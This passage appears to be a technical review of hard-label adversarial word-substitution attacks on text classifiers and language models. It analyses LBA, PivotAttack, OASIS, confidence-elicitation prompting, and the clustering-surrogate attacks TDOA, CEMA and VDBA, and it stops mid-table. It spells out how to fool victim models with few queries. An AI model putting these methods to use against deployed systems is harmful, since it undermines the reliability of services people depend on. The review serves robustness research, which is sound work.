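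The flip counts help. On short film reviews with a BERT classifier, 28.8% of the versions that LBA accepted had a wrong label, compared with 21.8% when it used quality alone. Even with the flip counts, about seven in ten of these queries return the original label.

Guo and colleagues set their smallest budgets at 50 to 400 queries, depending on text length. The results on BERT were:

| Texts (average words) | Query budget | ASR, all three | Words changed, LBA | Words changed, HQA-Attack | Words changed, LeapAttack |
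|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (20) | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0% | 25.2% | 23.6% |
| News (43) | 100 | 78.0% | 14.3% | 33.7% | 31.8% |
| Yelp reviews (152) | 200 | 97.1% | 8.2% | 23.7% | 23.0% |
| Long film reviews (215) | 400 | 87.3% | 4.2% | 17.9% | 19.9% |

The methods have the same attack success rate because they share the random start. If the start finds a text that BERT mislabels within the query budget, the attack has succeeded, and later queries only improve that text. LBA therefore fools BERT as often as the other methods with this start, but changes fewer words. The difference shrinks as the budget grows. With 150 queries for short reviews, LBA changed 12% of the words and HQA-Attack changed 14%. TextFooler had access to BERT's scores but succeeded on only 13.7% of short reviews within 50 queries, because it uses about one query per word before it replaces anything.

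Against a victim listed as GPT-4o, the attack success rate was about 72% for short film reviews with 50 queries and 51% for Yelp reviews with 200. LBA changed 20% of the words in the short reviews and 22% in the Yelp reviews, while HQA-Attack changed 32% and 31%. These figures may not describe GPT-4o itself, because the version given is GPT-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20, the name of a small text-to-speech model. Replacing a fifth of the words also probably makes a text read oddly, and human raters often disagreed with the original label even on the short reviews altered by LBA, which changed fewer words.

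Open labels cause two problems for LBA, because it uses the same test to decide whether an attack has succeeded and which positions gain weight. If synonyms at one position keep turning "Joy" into "Happy", each change multiplies that position's weight by 2.7, and the search concentrates there. Comparing groups of labels instead of strings fixes both problems. If each text has several labels, the attacker could add the fraction of labels lost to the count instead of a whole flip. But real flips are rarer than changed strings, so the counts may hardly grow within 50 queries.

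LBA also starts from zero with every new text, since a count for "position 7" doesn't apply to the next one. Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, reused what earlier queries revealed by tying it to words instead of positions. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on all earlier queries to predict which words are associated with success, and used it to rank the words of the next text. This cut a TextFooler-style search on long film reviews from 1,134 queries per text to 430. A further trick that depends on the victim's scores reduced this only to 404. The regression needs to know whether each past query succeeded, so with open labels it too depends on a sensible definition of success.

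### PivotAttack: finding the words that hold a label in place

Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, published in March, start from the intact text again. They look for a small set of words $S$ that keeps the label stable whatever happens to the others. For a random text $z$ that keeps $S$ and masks some of the remaining words, the measure is

$$p_S = P\left(f(z) = f(x)\right)$$

In one example from a film review, keeping only "great" does not preserve the label with enough confidence, but keeping both "great" and "character" does. The attack then replaces these two words with near synonyms, chooses the version closest to the original, and skips versions that change too large a share of the text.

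PivotAttack builds the set one word at a time, because estimating $p_S$ for every possible set would use up the query budget. It treats each choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, which is like finding the best of several slot machines in a limited number of pulls. Each possible set is a machine, and each query is a pull that shows whether the label stayed the same. PivotAttack focuses its queries on the sets that are hardest to tell apart. This stage can use up to 80% of the budget. Before this stage, PivotAttack queries a few masked versions of each text and drops texts whose label looks too stable to change.

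The underlying algorithm guarantees that the chosen set is within $\epsilon$ of the best one with probability at least $1-\delta$. Liang and colleagues set $\epsilon = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.85$, which guarantees only a 15% chance of choosing a set within 0.9 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 queries, the bandit is in practice a rule of thumb, but a useful one. Removing it lowered the ASR on short film reviews from 49.8% to 46.3% in a test with 300 queries and an older neural network.

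With 100 queries per text, PivotAttack changed BERT's label on 47.5% of short film reviews, compared with 41.3% for the best rival, and on 9.7% of Yelp reviews, where one rival did equally well. Against a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, it changed the label on 32.1% of the film reviews and 3.9% of the Yelp reviews, compared with 30.0% and 3.7% for the best rival. The paper's highest rate was 93.5%, on Yahoo questions classified by the same model without fine-tuning, but that model had assigned the right topic to only 23.7% of the questions before any attack.

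These rates are lower than LBA's, but the two papers use different rules. Both test LeapAttack against BERT on short film reviews with 100 queries. Guo and colleagues report an ASR of 93.6% with 17% of the words changed, while Liang and colleagues report 37.6% with 5%. The limit on changed words probably explains most of this gap. The lower success rate is the better guide for texts that have to pass a human reader.

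Comparing labels exactly harms PivotAttack before it replaces any words. If masking changes the label from "Joy" to "Happy", the attack records that the label changed. Free-text labels almost never stay exactly the same, so every set of words appears to have little influence, the attack keeps adding words, and the first stage runs out of queries. Comparing groups of labels instead solves this when the model returns a single label. When it returns several, the attacker can replace the yes-or-no result with the share of original labels that remain, because the bandit's bounds also hold for scores between 0 and 1. The attack can then use the loss of some labels to guide its search, whereas a plain replace-and-restore search would ignore it.

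### OASIS: running several attacks in a row

Different attacks work on different texts, so a second attack can succeed on some texts where the first failed. In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) searched for the best sequence of three out of seven hard-label attacks. They scored sequences by attacking a local BERT model on 100 film reviews, favoring a high attack success rate and few changed words. The best sequence was HQA-Attack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker, and they used it throughout. VIWHard uses a local model to find important words, and TextHacker keeps a table of which words mattered in earlier attempts. The three attacks share 1,000 queries. Each starts from the original text, and the sequence ends when one changes the label with at most 10% of the words replaced and a similarity of at least 0.9.

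Chen and colleagues search with a genetic algorithm because they consider testing every sequence impractical. But seven attacks allow only $7 \times 6 \times 5 = 210$ ordered sequences of three different attacks, and a population of 30 over ten generations could use more evaluations than that.

On fine-tuned Qwen2.5, the sequence compares with its own first member as follows:

| Texts | HQA-Attack alone | OASIS | Difference (points) |
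|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 37.5% | 42.0% | 4.5 |
| News | 40.4% | 41.2% | 0.8 |
| Yahoo questions | 55.8% | 56.5% | 0.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 61.3% | 64.2% | 2.9 |

The gains are larger elsewhere, such as 52.3% against 36.5% for film-review sentences on a convolutional network. Chen and colleagues also tested a sequence of the three strongest single attacks, which likewise begins with HQA-Attack. It reached only 49.5% on the Yahoo questions, although HQA-Attack alone reached 55.8%. A later attack can't undo an earlier success, so the sequence should do at least as well as HQA-Attack alone. The two figures probably come from different conditions, in which case a lead of less than one point means little.

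A loose success test would be especially harmful here. If HQA-Attack changed the label from "Joy" to "Happy", the test would count that as a success and the other two attacks would never run. All three attacks need the group test, because if only the final check were stricter, HQA-Attack would still use some of the shared budget on refining texts with trivial label changes, which the check would then reject.

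### Asking the model how sure it is

An attacker can get feedback from a language model by asking it about its own answers, which isn't possible with older classifiers. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) uses this feedback in place of the missing scores. Its method is the CE Attack that Wang and colleagues compared with TDOA.

The attack sends two prompts for each version of a text. The first asks for several guesses at the label, 20 for sentiment and news. The second asks how confident the model is in each guess, from "Highest" to "Lowest". These words are worth 5 down to 1 points, and a class's share of all points serves as its probability. In a simplified version with four guesses and one starting point per class, the calculation looks like this:

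| Text | Guesses and confidence | Points, Positive : Negative | Score for Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Positive (Highest, High, Medium), Negative (Low) | 13 : 3 | 0.81 |
| One synonym | Positive (High, Medium), Negative (Medium, Low) | 8 : 6 | 0.57 |

The label is still Positive, so a hard-label attack could not distinguish the two texts. The elicited score shows progress, so the search keeps the synonym. It then moves on to other words, up to five in total, until the label changes.

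Formento and colleagues compared the method with SSPAttack, which replaces and restores words:

| Victim | Task | ASR, SSPAttack | ASR, confidence elicitation | Queries per success, SSPAttack | Queries per success, confidence elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Film reviews | 9.7% | 19.7% | 83 | 26 |
| Llama 3 8B | News | 26.7% | 30.7% | 153 | 42 |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes/no questions | 29.7% | 45.7% | 20 | 11 |
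| GPT-4o | Film reviews | 5.3% | 14.6% | 61 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | News | 1.1% | 9.2% | 144 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | Yes/no questions | 20.0% | 29.7% | 19 | 21 |

The GPT-4o figures come from about 100 texts per task, so 1.1% is a single text. A larger search with more synonyms raised the rates on GPT-4o to 28.4%, 14.8% and 36.8%, but it needed 412 queries per success on news. The query counts also seem to treat the two prompts as one query. When the search could try only one synonym for each of at most five words, the reported average on reviews and news was 4.5 to 5.7 queries, which is consistent with counting one query per version of the text. If so, an attacker who pays for each prompt would pay for roughly twice the reported number.

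The attack needs only a confidence score that tends to fall as the text gets closer to causing an error, so the model's stated confidence does not have to be accurate. The attack worked best on the yes/no questions, even though stated confidence there barely separated Llama's right answers from its wrong ones (0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

These tests used a temperature near zero. At 0.7, confidence elicitation's ASR on news rose from 38.3% to 78.4% for Mistral 7B, while SSPAttack's fell from 20.0% to 10.8%. Random variation would produce this pattern, because confidence elicitation tries about 40 versions and stops at the first wrong label, whereas SSPAttack has to keep the wrong label through many more queries.

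With open labels, there is no fixed set of classes among which to divide the confidence points. The attacker can instead group similar labels, such as "Joy" and "Happy", and add up the points for each group. The search stops when another group has the highest total. If the victim returns several labels, the second prompt can ask for its confidence in each one separately, and the search can try to lower the sum. Translation is harder because a model can be less confident in a translation that is still correct. The method also requires control over the prompt, which someone who sees only an application's output does not have.

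## Turning open outputs into a few coarse classes by clustering

A search that compares groups of answers, treating "Favourable" and "Positive" as the same, needs a way to form the groups. Writing a table of synonyms by hand is difficult when the label list is hidden. TDOA, by Wang and colleagues, forms the groups automatically. It queries the victim on 50 auxiliary texts, sorts the pairs of text and answer into three clusters, and treats each cluster as a class. The attacker can then train a surrogate model on three fixed classes, however varied the victim's answers are.

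### From answers to class numbers

TDOA sends each auxiliary text $x_i$ to the victim and receives the labels $y_i^1, \dots, y_i^l$. A pre-trained embedding model $f_{\text{pre}}$, which is T5 in the main tests, turns the text into one vector and its labels into another:

$$E_i^{\text{text}} = f_{\text{pre}}(x_i), \qquad E_i^{\text{label}} = f_{\text{pre}}(y_i^1, y_i^2, \dots, y_i^l)$$

The embedding model receives all the labels of a text together, so outputs with different numbers of labels, such as "Joy" and "Joy, Surprise, Love", become vectors of the same length. It also handles labels outside the list, because it accepts any string.

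TDOA then joins the two vectors end to end, and a clustering function $f_c$ assigns the result to one of $k$ clusters:

$$E_i = \mathrm{Concat}(E_i^{\text{text}}, E_i^{\text{label}}), \qquad y_{\text{cg}}^i = f_c(E_i) \in \{C_{\text{cg}}^1, \dots, C_{\text{cg}}^k\}$$

The cluster number $y_{\text{cg}}^i$ is the text's coarse class ("cg" stands for "coarse-grained"). The surrogate model trains on the 50 pairs of text and coarse class.

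The two related attacks use variants of this procedure. CEMA attacks several tasks at once, so Wang and colleagues embed each task's output separately and join all these vectors to the text's vector. VDBA never queries the victim, so Wang and colleagues cluster only the texts.

TDOA's clustering method is K-means. It divides the vectors into $K$ groups $S_1, \dots, S_K$ so that they lie as close as possible to the average of their own group:

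$$\min_{S_1,\dots,S_K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{i \in S_k} \lVert E_i - \mu_k \rVert^2, \qquad \mu_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|} \sum_{i \in S_k} E_i$$

Checking every possible division would take too long, so the usual algorithm, Lloyd's, starts from a guess at the centres and repeats two steps. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre $\mu_k$, then recalculates each centre as the average of its vectors. It stops when no vector changes group. The sum never rises, but the algorithm can stop at a division that is not the best.

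Because the vectors are joined, the squared distance between two items is the sum of two parts:

$$\lVert E_i - E_j \rVert^2 = \lVert E_i^{\text{text}} - E_j^{\text{text}} \rVert^2 + \lVert E_i^{\text{label}} - E_j^{\text{label}} \rVert^2$$

TDOA gives both parts the same weight, so the subject of a text can affect its class as much as the victim's answer does. A complaint about a meal might be grouped with a compliment about a meal instead of a complaint about a train.

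### A toy case with six texts

Suppose a victim model gives free-form answers to six short texts, and we represent each answer with an invented vector whose first number rises with pleasantness and whose second rises with excitement. The numbers in a real embedding have no such simple meaning.

| | Text | Victim's answer | Text vector | Answer vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The parcel came early and the note was lovely | Joy, Surprise, Love | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.9, 0.7) |
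| B | My sister passed her exam | Happy | (0.9, 0.8) | (0.9, 0.6) |
| C | They cancelled the concert again | Disappointment, Annoyance | (0.2, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.6) |
| D | Someone scratched my new car | Angry | (0.2, 0.7) | (0.1, 0.8) |
| E | The meeting starts at noon | No emotion | (0.5, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.1) |
| F | The shop closes at six | Informative | (0.5, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.2) |

Joining the vectors of A gives (0.8, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7). Suppose K-means starts with A, C and D as its three centres, which is a poor guess because two of them are complaints:

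| Round | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | C, E, F | D | 0.42 |
| 2 | A, B | E, F | C, D | 0.08 |

In the first round, the factual texts E and F join C because C is the nearest of the three centres. This moves the centre of cluster 2 to about (0.40, 0.27, 0.37, 0.30). In the second round, C's squared distance is 0.26 to this new centre but only 0.08 to D, so C moves to cluster 3. A third round changes nothing.

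The six different answers have become three class numbers. "Happy" and "Joy, Surprise, Love" share a class, although they have no word in common. A person would call the three clusters positive, neutral and negative, but the surrogate model needs only the numbers.

The clusters contain pairs of text and answer, so they aren't a dictionary of synonyms. The answer "Surprise" could be in one cluster for a text about a party and in another for a text about a bill. An attacker who only wants to compare a victim's answers before and after an edit would do better to cluster the answers alone, since the text barely changes.

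### Clustering 50 long vectors

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and K-means can fail badly with few points in many dimensions. Lederman, Silva-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Catastrophic Failure of the k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions* that, with enough noise and enough dimensions, Lloyd's algorithm returns almost any starting division of the data unchanged, even when other methods easily find the true groups.

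The failure arises because each vector is included in its own cluster's average and so pulls that centre towards itself. In a cluster of $c$ vectors with noise variance $\sigma^2$, noise adds $(1 - 1/c)\sigma^2$ per dimension to a vector's expected squared distance from its own centre, but $(1 + 1/c)\sigma^2$ to its distance from another centre of the same size. With fifty texts in three clusters, each cluster has about 17 texts, so the factors are 0.94 and 1.06. For two clusters of 17, the formulas of Lederman and colleagues imply that this difference can keep even a single misplaced vector in the wrong cluster once the noise variance exceeds about 15 times the variance of the true centres. Above that threshold, adding dimensions makes the error more likely.

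The proof probably doesn't cover TDOA. It needs the number of dimensions to be on the order of the cube of the number of points, or about 125,000 for 50 texts, while two standard Sentence-T5 vectors joined together have 1,536. It also assumes that noise is equally strong in every direction, which is not true of language-model embeddings. *An Observation on Lloyd's k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions* (2025), which proves a related result, describes its bound as conservative and leaves open what happens with more modest numbers of dimensions. In simulations with 20 points per class, Lederman and colleagues found a wide range of settings where Lloyd's algorithm did poorly and spectral clustering, which groups points by a network of similarities, did well. A simple check is to run K-means from several random starts, since very different results would mean that the clusters depend mostly on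 the starting guess.

### The hypothesis behind the coarse classes

All three attacks depend on the same assumption under different names. It is the "Coarse-grained Label Transfer Attack Hypothesis" for TDOA, the "Deep-level Attack Hypothesis" for CEMA and the "High-level Attack Hypothesis" for VDBA. If $f_s$ is a surrogate trained on coarse classes and $f_v$ is the victim, the prediction is

$$f_s(x) \neq f_s(\tilde{x}) \;\Rightarrow\; f_v(x) \neq f_v(\tilde{x})$$

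where $\tilde{x}$ is the altered text. For victims that return several labels, TDOA's version predicts that the overlap between the old and new labels will shrink towards nothing. VDBA illustrates the idea with dog breeds. If an edit moves a picture of a corgi from "dog" to "non-dog" on the surrogate, it should also move the picture away from "corgi" on a victim that distinguishes breeds.

The prediction depends on the empirical claim that an edit that changes the surrogate's class also moves the victim's answer into a different broad group. It also depends on the logical claim that an answer in a different group must be a different answer, which is true by definition if each fine label belongs to exactly one coarse class. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) accordingly defines errors between coarse classes as a special case of ordinary adversarial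 errors. The prediction can therefore fail because the edit doesn't transfer or because the clustering puts the same victim label in more than one group.

A fine label can change while the coarse class stays the same. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (2025) describes an image attack that aims for this kind of change and stops as soon as it occurs. An attack that tries to change the coarse class is therefore attempting something harder than the usual success rate requires. Changing "admiration" to "approval" would count as a success, but a surrogate that labels both "positive" can't guide the attack towards that change. The advantage is that the attacker doesn't need to learn the victim's boundary between the two labels, which would be hard to do from 50 texts.

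The most direct evidence comes from a test in which Wang and colleagues replaced TDOA's clustered surrogate with conventional ones. The replacements were another GoEmotions classifier for attacks on the multi-label victims and Claude for attacks on the GPT models. On average, LI-ASR fell by 26 percentage points and ASR by 23, while the altered texts were only 0.01 closer to the originals in cosine similarity.

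This is a large effect, but the coarse classes may not explain all of it. Unlike the replacements, the clustered surrogate was trained on the victim's outputs for some of the texts under attack. A fairer comparison would train two surrogates on the same 50 texts, one with the victim's fine labels and one with the clusters. TDOA's success rates can't test the prediction directly either, because the attack also stops when a text differs too much from the original, so some of the altered texts may never have changed class on the surrogate.

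### Texts that break the hypothesis

A single text can have labels from two broad groups, but K-means must put it in one cluster. Suppose a victim classifier tags "I can't believe they cancelled the trip" with Disappointment and Surprise. In the GoEmotions grouping set out in *ISBC* (2026), disappointment is one of 11 negative emotions, and surprise is one of four ambiguous ones, along with confusion, curiosity and realization. In the annotators' ratings in *GoEmotions*, the ambiguous emotions are closer to the positive ones than to the negative ones.

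If the text falls in a mostly negative cluster, the attack tries to make it less negative. If this succeeds on the surrogate, the victim may then output "Surprise, Curiosity". Disappointment is gone, but Surprise remains because it was never a negative label, so the LI-ASR for this text is 0.5. Wang and colleagues give a similar example with the labels Disappointment, Annoyance, Remorse and Surprise, where removing all but Surprise would score 0.75. The hypothesis fails in its strict form because the old and new labels still overlap, but the attack gets most of the possible score, even though it would not help someone who wanted to remove the Surprise label.

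Such texts are probably a minority, since most GoEmotions comments have only one label, and others combine labels from the same group, such as joy and love. A model's answers on tweets or film reviews may be mixed more often or less often than the annotators' labels.

Clustering can also fail on texts with a single label. VDBA uses two clusters, and Wang and colleagues note that neutral texts often end up in a broadly positive or negative one. Because the "neutral" label can span both clusters, an edit can move a neutral text from the positive cluster to the negative one while the victim model still outputs "neutral".

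CEMA's illustration has a similar weakness. In it, the victim receives pictures of cats and birds and reports whether the animal is a mammal, whether it can fly and how many legs it has. An edit that makes the surrogate classify a cat as a "non-cat" is supposed to change all three answers. This works if the only alternative is a bird, but if the victim now takes the picture for a dog, all three answers stay the same. It therefore also matters which class the edit moves the input toward, which is why TDOA aims for the class farthest from the text.

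### Two clusters or four

CEMA and VDBA work best with two clusters, while TDOA's success rate keeps rising as the number increases to four. The CEMA figures below are the two averages that Wang and colleagues report for different sets of tests.

| Clusters | CEMA, ASR | TDOA, ASR | TDOA, LI-ASR | TDOA, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.83% and 64.55% | 38.03% | 35.84% | 0.976 |
| 3 | – | 43.47% | 40.71% | 0.970 |
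| 4 | 46.20% and 52.10% | 50.40% | 46.56% | 0.947 |

CEMA's attack success rate (ASR) falls by about 12 percentage points when the number of clusters rises from two to four. Its attacks on translation also do less damage, as BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation, rises from 0.16 to 0.41 in one set of tests and from 0.18 to 0.32 in the other. TDOA's ASR rises by about 12 points over the same range, but Wang and colleagues chose three clusters for TDOA to keep the altered texts closer to the originals.

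Wang and colleagues justify using two clusters in CEMA by arguing that three or four would eventually merge into two. This argument is weak because two clusters would also merge into one. Research on emotion embeddings supports the choice better. Iyer and colleagues ran K-means with 2 to 35 clusters on the internal vectors that seven language models produced for GoEmotions comments. In every model, the clusters were most clearly separated when there were two, and these matched the division between positive and negative comments with a balanced accuracy of 78% to 84%. Neutral and ambiguous comments did not fit this division, as VDBA's failing case would suggest. K-means needed three to six clusters to recover most of the achievable match with seven emotion families.

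In the toy case, the best division into two clusters groups the factual texts E and F with the complaints. With three clusters, E and F have their own class. With four, the complaints split into "Disappointment, Annoyance" and "Angry", so an attack that accepts any change of class could stop after turning disappointment into anger on the surrogate. That changes the meaning less than leaving the negative group would, so it is less likely to affect the victim. This would explain why CEMA gets worse with more clusters.

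Wang and colleagues attribute the opposite trend for TDOA to its farthest-class targeting. They argue that with more clusters, the farthest class is more distant from the original text, so the attack changes the meaning more. The geometry supports this explanation, because when a cluster splits, its old centre lies between the two new ones. At least one new centre is therefore at least as far from the text as the old one. K-means recalculates all its clusters when their number changes, so the farthest class isn't guaranteed to be more distant, but it is in the toy case. If we compare only text vectors, as TDOA does at this stage, the cosine similarity between text A and its farthest class is 0.98 with two clusters, 0.82 with three and 0.80 with four.

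The explanation is incomplete because TDOA stops as soon as the surrogate assigns any new class, not only the farthest one. More clusters create more borders, and a text near a border should need a smaller edit to change class. But similarity fell, averaging 0.947 with four clusters, just above the 0.94 at which TDOA stops even if the surrogate's class hasn't changed. Many texts may have reached this limit without changing class. If so, part of the higher success rate comes from heavier editing, regardless of direction.

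Heavier editing more plausibly explains the gain in ASR from three clusters to four than the gain from two to three. Going from two to three raised ASR by 5.4 points and lowered similarity by only 0.006, while going from three to four raised ASR by 6.9 points but lowered similarity by 0.023. The third cluster seems to help on its own, possibly by separating neutral texts from the rest, but the benefit of the fourth is unclear. A comparison at equal similarity would show whether the fourth cluster itself helps.

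Differences between the attacks could also contribute to the conflict. CEMA uses 100 auxiliary texts and spectral clustering, while TDOA uses 50 texts and K-means. CEMA also accepts altered texts with similarities down to 0.8 and combines three attack methods. A shortage of training texts per class is an unlikely cause. With four clusters, TDOA has about 12 texts per class and CEMA about 25, so a shortage should hurt TDOA more.

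One could test Wang and colleagues' explanation by running TDOA with two, three and four clusters, each with and without farthest-class targeting. If it is right, success should rise with the number of clusters only when the targeting is on. They tested the targeting separately but not across different numbers of clusters, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

### Does it matter what the clusters mean?

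If the attacks work by capturing broad meaning, a better embedding should produce better clusters and more successful attacks. All three papers tested this by replacing the embedding model. One replacement was a one-hot encoding, which does not represent meaning. Each word has its own position in the vector, set to 1 if the word is present and 0 if not. The squared distance between any two different one-word labels is therefore 2, so "Joy" is as far from "Happy" as from "Anger".

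| Attack | Embeddings compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TDOA | T5, CLIP, XLNet, one-hot | ASR and LI-ASR between 40% and 50%, with no consistent winner |
| CEMA | mT5, XLM-R, one-hot | ASR around 67.7% for all three |
| VDBA | T5, CLIP, one-hot | ASR about 1.5 points lower for one-hot |

The clustering method also made little difference to ASR. CEMA reached 67.7% with spectral clustering, 65.2% with K-means and 65.1% with BIRCH, which builds a tree of small clusters and then merges them. On tweets, TDOA's ASR ranged from 50.3% to 51.9% across the same three methods, but its LI-ASR varied more, from 41.4% to 53.7%.

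Wang and colleagues describe these variations as random. If so, a 12-point difference in LI-ASR can arise by chance, which makes the 10.7-point rise between two clusters and four less impressive. The rise is better supported than that difference, though, because it is an average over two datasets and appears in both measures at every step. Repeating each test with new auxiliary texts and new starting points for K-means would show how large the random variation is.

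One-hot vectors still provide some information for clustering. A language model with a list of six emotions in its prompt gives many texts exactly the same label, and identical labels have identical one-hot vectors. Clusters can then group texts that have the same label or share words. But one-hot vectors don't capture the similarity between "Joy" and "Happy", so they should do worst when the victim rarely repeats a label. The published averages don't isolate that case, although that is when an attacker most needs the clusters.

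Trained embeddings may also capture emotion poorly here. Iyer and colleagues compared clusters with human labels using adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. For the smallest model they tested, Llama 3.2 1B, clusters of plain text scored 0.106 against the 28 GoEmotions labels and 0.056 against four sentiment classes. Prompting the model to identify the emotion before taking the vectors raised the scores to 0.171 and 0.129. These figures are only a rough guide, because the three attacks use other embedding models and don't include a prompt about emotion, but they help explain why a trained embedding might have little advantage. The problem would affect VDBA most, because it has no victim outputs to add to its text vectors.

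VDBA also works on tasks whose labels don't divide naturally into two opposing groups, such as sorting questions into types like people, places and numbers. K-means still returns two clusters for these tasks. Using them, VDBA changed the answers of question classifiers on about 43% of texts, which is close to its success rate on emotions, and those of news classifiers on 42% to 46%.

These results fit two explanations. The clusters may capture enough meaning from repeated words and labels that a better embedding adds nothing. Or a surrogate may find the important words in a text by learning almost any division of the outputs, and changing those words is enough to disturb the victim model. The similar results of K-means and spectral clustering fit both explanations, because K-means may have found good clusters despite its weakness in high dimensions, or cluster quality may not matter.

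An experimenter could separate the explanations by assigning the 50 auxiliary texts to three classes at random and leaving the rest of TDOA unchanged, which would require no extra set-up queries. A success rate close to the usual 43% would mean that clustering contributes almost nothing, while a sharp drop would show that the attack depends on what the texts in each cluster have in common.

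## Training surrogate models on few or no victim outputs

An attacker who has sorted 50 auxiliary texts into three coarse classes can train a surrogate model on them and use it to test changes to a text without querying the victim model. Fifty texts are far too few to reproduce a classifier with 28 labels, so the method can work only if the surrogate doesn't have to be a copy of the victim. Later attacks differ in how many victim outputs they use, how many candidates they prepare for each text, and how they choose which candidate to send to the victim.

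### What the surrogate learns

The surrogate never sees the victim's labels, which only help to form the coarse classes. In TDOA, Wang and colleagues choose the surrogate's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average squared error over the $n$ auxiliary texts:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\lVert y_{\text{cg}}^i - f_s(x_i;\theta)\right\rVert^2$$

The formula makes sense if the class $y_{\text{cg}}^i$ is a vector with one entry per class. For a text in the first of three classes, the target is (1, 0, 0), and a prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has an error of 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14. If the classes were represented by the numbers 1, 2 and 3 instead, confusing class 1 with class 3 would produce four times the error of confusing it with class 2, even though the order of the clusters is arbitrary.

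Both methods train their surrogates for only a few updates. TDOA trains on 50 texts for three epochs in batches of 32, which makes six updates. CEMA trains each surrogate on 80 texts for five epochs in batches of 64, which makes ten. Both surrogates have 12 layers of 768 units, like the standard BERT model, and the 418 MB that Wang and colleagues report for each CEMA surrogate is consistent with BERT's roughly 110 million parameters. So few updates can't train a network of this size from scratch, so the surrogates presumably start from published weights, although neither paper says so. The learning rate printed for CEMA is 120 times TDOA's and high enough to ruin such weights, so it may be a misprint.

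The surrogate supplies the scores that the victim withholds. Suppose a victim tags "The parcel came early and the note was lovely" with three emotions, and an invented surrogate puts the text in a positive class:

| Change | Victim's labels | Surrogate's score for the positive class |
|---|---|---|
| none | Joy, Surprise, Love | 0.92 |
| "parcel" to "package" | Joy, Surprise, Love | 0.91 |
| "early" to "promptly" | Joy, Surprise, Love | 0.88 |
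| "lovely" to "sweet" | Joy, Surprise, Love | 0.74 |

The victim's labels don't help the attacker, but the surrogate's scores point to "lovely". The attack can transfer if the victim also relies on that word, whatever the victim's labels are called. A surrogate can therefore misclassify many texts and still be useful, but it fails when it relies on words that don't affect the victim's output. For example, if most complaints among the 50 texts happen to mention parcels, the surrogate may treat "parcel" as a sign of a complaint, and an attack could waste its changes on that word.

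### Coarse classes or a conventional surrogate

The evidence that coarse classes help comes from the test in which using a conventional surrogate lowered TDOA's LI-ASR by 26 points and its ASR by 23 points. Subtracting these losses from TDOA's averages leaves poor results for the conventional surrogates, an LI-ASR of about 15% and an ASR of about 21%. For comparison, randomly deleting letters, the control in the CEMA tests, changed 14% to 18% of the answers of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

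Part of the explanation may be that the replacements don't suit TDOA, which ranks words by small changes in the surrogate's probabilities. The conventional surrogate for the attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 was Claude, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how they obtained probabilities from it. If they had only its labels, most words would tie at zero and the ranking would be close to random.

The attacks on the multi-label victims used other GoEmotions models as surrogates, which return probabilities. But TDOA stops editing once the surrogate's answer changes, and an answer drawn from 28 fine labels changes sooner than one drawn from three broad classes. Some of the gain from coarse classes therefore probably comes from heavier editing. The similarity scores fit this explanation, averaging about 0.98 with the conventional surrogates and 0.97 with the clustered ones, which is about a 50% increase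 in the distance from a perfect score of 1.

The clustered surrogate was trained on 50 of the texts under attack, but this can't directly explain much of the gap. In the CEMA tests, the same two datasets contain 2,210 film reviews and 2,000 tweets. If TDOA used all of them, perfect success on 50 texts would add at most 2.5 points to the success rate. Training on the same kind of text as the texts under attack could matter more, since the GoEmotions models were trained on Reddit comments.

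### CEMA: several candidates and a vote

CEMA, which Wang and colleagues presented at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2025, chooses more carefully which texts to send to the victim. It trains a surrogate on 100 auxiliary texts, then runs three existing attack methods on it. HotFlip and FD alter characters using the surrogate's gradients, which the attacker can compute because the surrogate runs locally. TextBugger alters both characters and words.

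Each method produces one altered version of the text. CEMA discards versions with a similarity of 0.8 or less and has to choose among the remaining candidates without asking the victim. For this it retrains the surrogate several times, each time on a random 80% of the auxiliary texts, and counts how many of the $w$ retrained models each candidate fools:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{w} \mathbf{1}\left[f_s^k(\tilde{x}_i^j) \neq f_s^k(x_i)\right], \qquad h = \arg\max_j \left(I_{ij} + p_c^j\right)$$

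Here $\tilde{x}_i^j$ is candidate $j$ for text $x_i$, and $p_c^j$ is the fall in the probability that the original surrogate gives to its original class. Because $p_c^j$ is below 1, it only breaks ties. In an invented case with six surrogates, the choice might look like this:

| Method | Similarity | Surrogates fooled | Fall in probability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 0.91 | 5 | 0.42 | 5.42 |
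| FD | 0.76 | – | – | discarded |
| TextBugger | 0.94 | 5 | 0.61 | 5.61 |

CEMA would send the TextBugger version. The vote should filter out candidates that exploit a quirk of one surrogate, but it is less informative than a vote among six independent models. Two random samples of 80 texts from the same 100 share 64 on average, so the surrogates are trained on mostly the same texts and probably make many of the same mistakes.

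Wang and colleagues tested CEMA on four small classifiers, two for film reviews and two for emotions, and attacked each with both kinds of text. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent. The "best rival" column shows the strongest of eight other attacks on each victim, and the last three columns show CEMA with only TextBugger, with ten auxiliary texts, and with 100 auxiliary texts from the other dataset.

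| Texts | Victim | Best rival | CEMA | One method | Ten texts | Other dataset |
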